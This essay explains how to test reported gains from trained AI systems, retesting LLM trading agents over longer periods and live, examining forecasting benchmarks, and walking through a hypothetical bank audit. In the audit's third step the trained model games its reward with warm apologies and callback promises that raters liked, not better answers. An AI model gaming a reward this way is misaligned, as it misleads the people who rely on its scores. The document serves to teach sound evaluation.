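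The formula assumes independent views, but one person often contributes many. Suppose 10,000 people in each group see 100 pages each, and any two views by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The formula given earlier for correlated questions shows that each group's million views are equivalent to 168,000 independent ones, which is still enough. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to only 48,000.

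Testing for a more meaningful outcome usually requires more data. If one view in a thousand leads to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement in purchases takes about 3.9 million independent views per group, 32 times as many as for clicks. A team that can't collect that many can still measure purchases to rule out a large fall, but it shouldn't describe an inconclusive result as evidence of no harm.

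### What longer tests did to published trading results

Trading research offers the clearest comparison between reported gains and later tests. The original tests were often short. The trading agent FinMem was tested for six months on five shares, and TradingAgents for three months on three shares. Many tests also left out basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems and found that only 50 were reported to keep training and test data in time order, and only 47 to include explicit trading costs.

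Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, with a framework called FINSABER, which covers more than 100 shares from 2004 to 2024. For each period, it draws on the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the start, including those that later disappeared from the market. Testing only today's well-known companies would favour any strategy that buys shares, because those companies have already succeeded.

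The team first repeated the original test from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published return on Tesla shares was 61.8%, but in the repeat it made 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. On Microsoft, the published return was 23.3%, and the repeats gave −7.1% and 12.8% respectively. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a further FINSABER run in which the Microsoft return was −22.0% over eight months, after trading costs. They consider this consistent with overfitting. But the return on a single share over a few months is so noisy that its sign could easily change without overfitting.

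The long test is better evidence. Here are the average results for shares that FINSABER chose at random and for shares that had recently risen:

| Strategy | Random shares: annual return | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

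FinAgent made more money than buy and hold on recent winners, but its risk-adjusted return was much lower. Li and colleagues report that buy and hold did significantly better than both agents on both groups of shares. The language models' training data probably covered many of these years, which should have helped them, so memory cannot explain the poor results.

They also conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The first claim is well supported. In years when the index rose at least 20%, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buy and hold. There is very little evidence for the second claim, because 2008 was the only year in the period when the index fell by 20% or more.

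### Separating market exposure from skill

An agent that holds shares makes money when the market rises, whether or not it chooses them well. The usual way to remove this effect is to fit a line to the agent's daily or monthly returns:

agent's return − cash return = α + β × (market return − cash return) + error

Beta (β) measures how strongly the agent's returns move with the market. Alpha (α) is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain.

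Suppose cash pays 4% and the market returns 20%. An agent with half its money in an index fund and half in cash earns 12%. Its β is 0.5, so the formula gives an expected return of 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12%, and its α is zero. If the market falls 20% the next year, the same agent loses 8% and beats the market by 12 points, still without any skill. An agent with the same β that earned 15% in the first year would have an α of 3%, which could come from skill, luck or some exposure the formula leaves out, such as a preference for fast-growing companies.

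In FINSABER, FinAgent's α on recent winners was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35, which implies a 95% interval from about −7% to 20%. An interval this wide is compatible with considerable skill or none, although Li and colleagues attribute the agents' results to a lack of genuine skill.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026), six models traded 56 large American shares in 91 simulated runs, covering the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. Wang regressed the returns on the market, company size, growth and recent price trends. Exposure to these factors accounted for a median 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts. No run had a significant α, the part of the return that these factors don't explain.

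That last result is weaker than it sounds, because one run's α has a standard error of about 7.2% a year. An agent with a true α of 5% a year would reach significance only about one time in ten, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 16 years of data. The average α over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because all the runs come from the same three market periods.

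Wang also tested individual decisions, which far outnumber the years. For each of 9,101 purchases and sales, a program substituted random shares from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these substitutes on average, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill. The agents timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

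Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7 points. A developer who compares one run before training with one run after it could easily mistake the variation between seeds for a gain.

The study also checks for leakage. It replays the model's recorded orders on copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen date is random. If anything the agent saw before that date changes, later information reached it. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted when the chosen dates matched the agent's trading decisions, but when the dates were at fixed intervals, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs. Such leaks can make a losing strategy look profitable. A simple rule for trading on headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched news to prices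 by calendar date, but lost 0.07% when each headline appeared only after its publication time.

The two studies show that general-purpose agents reading public news and prices had no reliable advantage, and that returns that look like skill can come from exposure. Neither study trained its agents against a historical reward, so the results don't rule out that training could produce an advantage.

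### Live records of trading agents

Live trading rules out leaked outcomes but not noise or unrealistic accounting. Nguyen and Pham list one favourable case, QuantAgents, which had a Sharpe ratio of 3.11 in a backtest on American shares and between 1.76 and 2.02 in live trading on Chinese and Hong Kong shares. The live period lasted at most nine months, so the standard error of the live Sharpe ratio is at least 1.15, and even the higher figure is less than two standard errors above zero.

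Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two much larger fleets of trading agents that their company ran over roughly six months. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real money in 12 joke-themed cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and 16.2% finished with a profit. The game charged 2.3% per trade and periodically eliminated the weakest currency, so this low share is weak evidence about the agents' judgement.

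The second fleet traded cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed money from June to August 2026. By late July it had lost $217,000, or $148,000 before fees. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made a profit, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders. That difference is only about 1.4 standard errors after correcting for the market moves that trades on the same day share. A simple calculation from the 353 trades gives more than three standard errors, but Barton and colleagues found that ignoring shared market moves makes intervals about 2.5 times too narrow.

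Most of the second fleet's accounts traded play money at live prices. The simulator filled every order at the current price, ignored the regular payments between holders of these contracts, and closed failing positions later than a real exchange would. Losses with real money would therefore probably have been larger. None of the eight trading styles, six prompt templates or nine groups of agents had a reliably positive result.

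In the same record, agents with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart, so a developer should check how much two copies of the same version differ before believing a difference between two versions. One p-value also moved from 0.007 to 0.19 and then back down to 0.028 as data came in. A developer who stops the test whenever the result looks good will report many false gains, so the end date has to be set at the start.

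### Forward tests of forecasting models

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known forward test for forecasters. It has 1,000 regularly renewed questions whose answers are unknown when a model submits its forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, also made forecasts on a random 200 of them. Epoch AI explains that some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of, for example, share prices or armed conflicts, and that a program checks for new outcomes every night.

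In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters' median. For the entry from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the test did not detect a difference, but this does not prove that there is none.

The human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, while the models answer new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the statistical adjustment linking the two becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect. As a commenter on the institute's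 *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, a single model is compared with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

A further problem is that entrants can answer market questions by submitting the current market price instead of making a forecast. Good Judgment suspects that several do, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Dominus (2026), *The Copier Line*, uses the price itself as the standard. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse on market questions than the price they were given. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would seem to beat it at the 5% level without that correction. Even forecasts as good as those of superforecasters have to beat the price to be profitable.

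*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus scored higher than the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the lead was not significant in one quarter. Those bots are now more than a year old. Good scores on such questions may not carry over to a developer's own field, because these benchmarks include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

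A developer can run a smaller forward test in the relevant field. The starting model and the trained model answer the same unresolved questions at the same time, and the developer stores both sets of dated forecasts. As with past questions, the developer should wait until every deadline has passed before scoring them. If the standard error estimated earlier from Turtel and colleagues' results is typical, the test needs about 2,500 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.01 improvement in the Brier score.

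### An audit of one reported gain

Tests of a reported gain should start with checks that take little effort and can be repeated, and end with those that use up data or affect customers. Suppose the bank trains its model on customer ratings from 2023 to 2025. On 2,000 held-out conversations from those years, the bank's reward model predicts that the trained model would satisfy 74% of customers, compared with 62% for the starting model, so the reported gain is 12 points.

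1. **Leakage.** The model could search the bank's help pages, and staff had updated some of them after the conversations took place. With the pages restored to their earlier versions, the gain falls to 9 points. This step catches later information in search results, files and questions. Information in the model's weights may remain until the later-period test.

2. **Trial count.** The team had scored 50 versions on the same conversations and reported the best. If each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, the best of 50 equally good versions would appear about 3 points better than it is. The team scores the chosen version on 2,000 unused conversations and gets a gain of 7 points. This step catches overfitting to the conversations used for selection, but a faulty reward would pass it.

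3. **Independent measure.** Staff check both models' replies to 1,000 of these questions without knowing which model wrote them. The new model is correct 71% of the time and the old one 68%. The highest-scoring replies contain warm apologies and promises to call back, which customers had rated well. This step catches reward hacking, and shows that most of the predicted gain in satisfaction did not come from better answers.

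4. **Later period.** Staff repeat the check on 1,000 conversations from 2026, after the ratings and the model's knowledge cutoff. The gain in correct answers is now only 1 point. On the 200 questions about savings, the new model does 10 points worse than the old one because it recommends an account that the bank closed in January. This step catches distribution shift and any remaining help from remembered facts. The bank decides to keep the old model for savings questions.

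5. **Live test.** The bank randomly assigns 25,000 customers to the old model and 25,000 to the new arrangement, and counts each customer once. That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 19% in the share who write again about the same problem within a week. The share falls to 19.2%, a difference of 0.8 points with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.5. This step catches harmful reactions from real users that the staff's checks could not reveal. The bank can now claim a small reduction in repeat questions, but not a 12-point rise in satisfaction.
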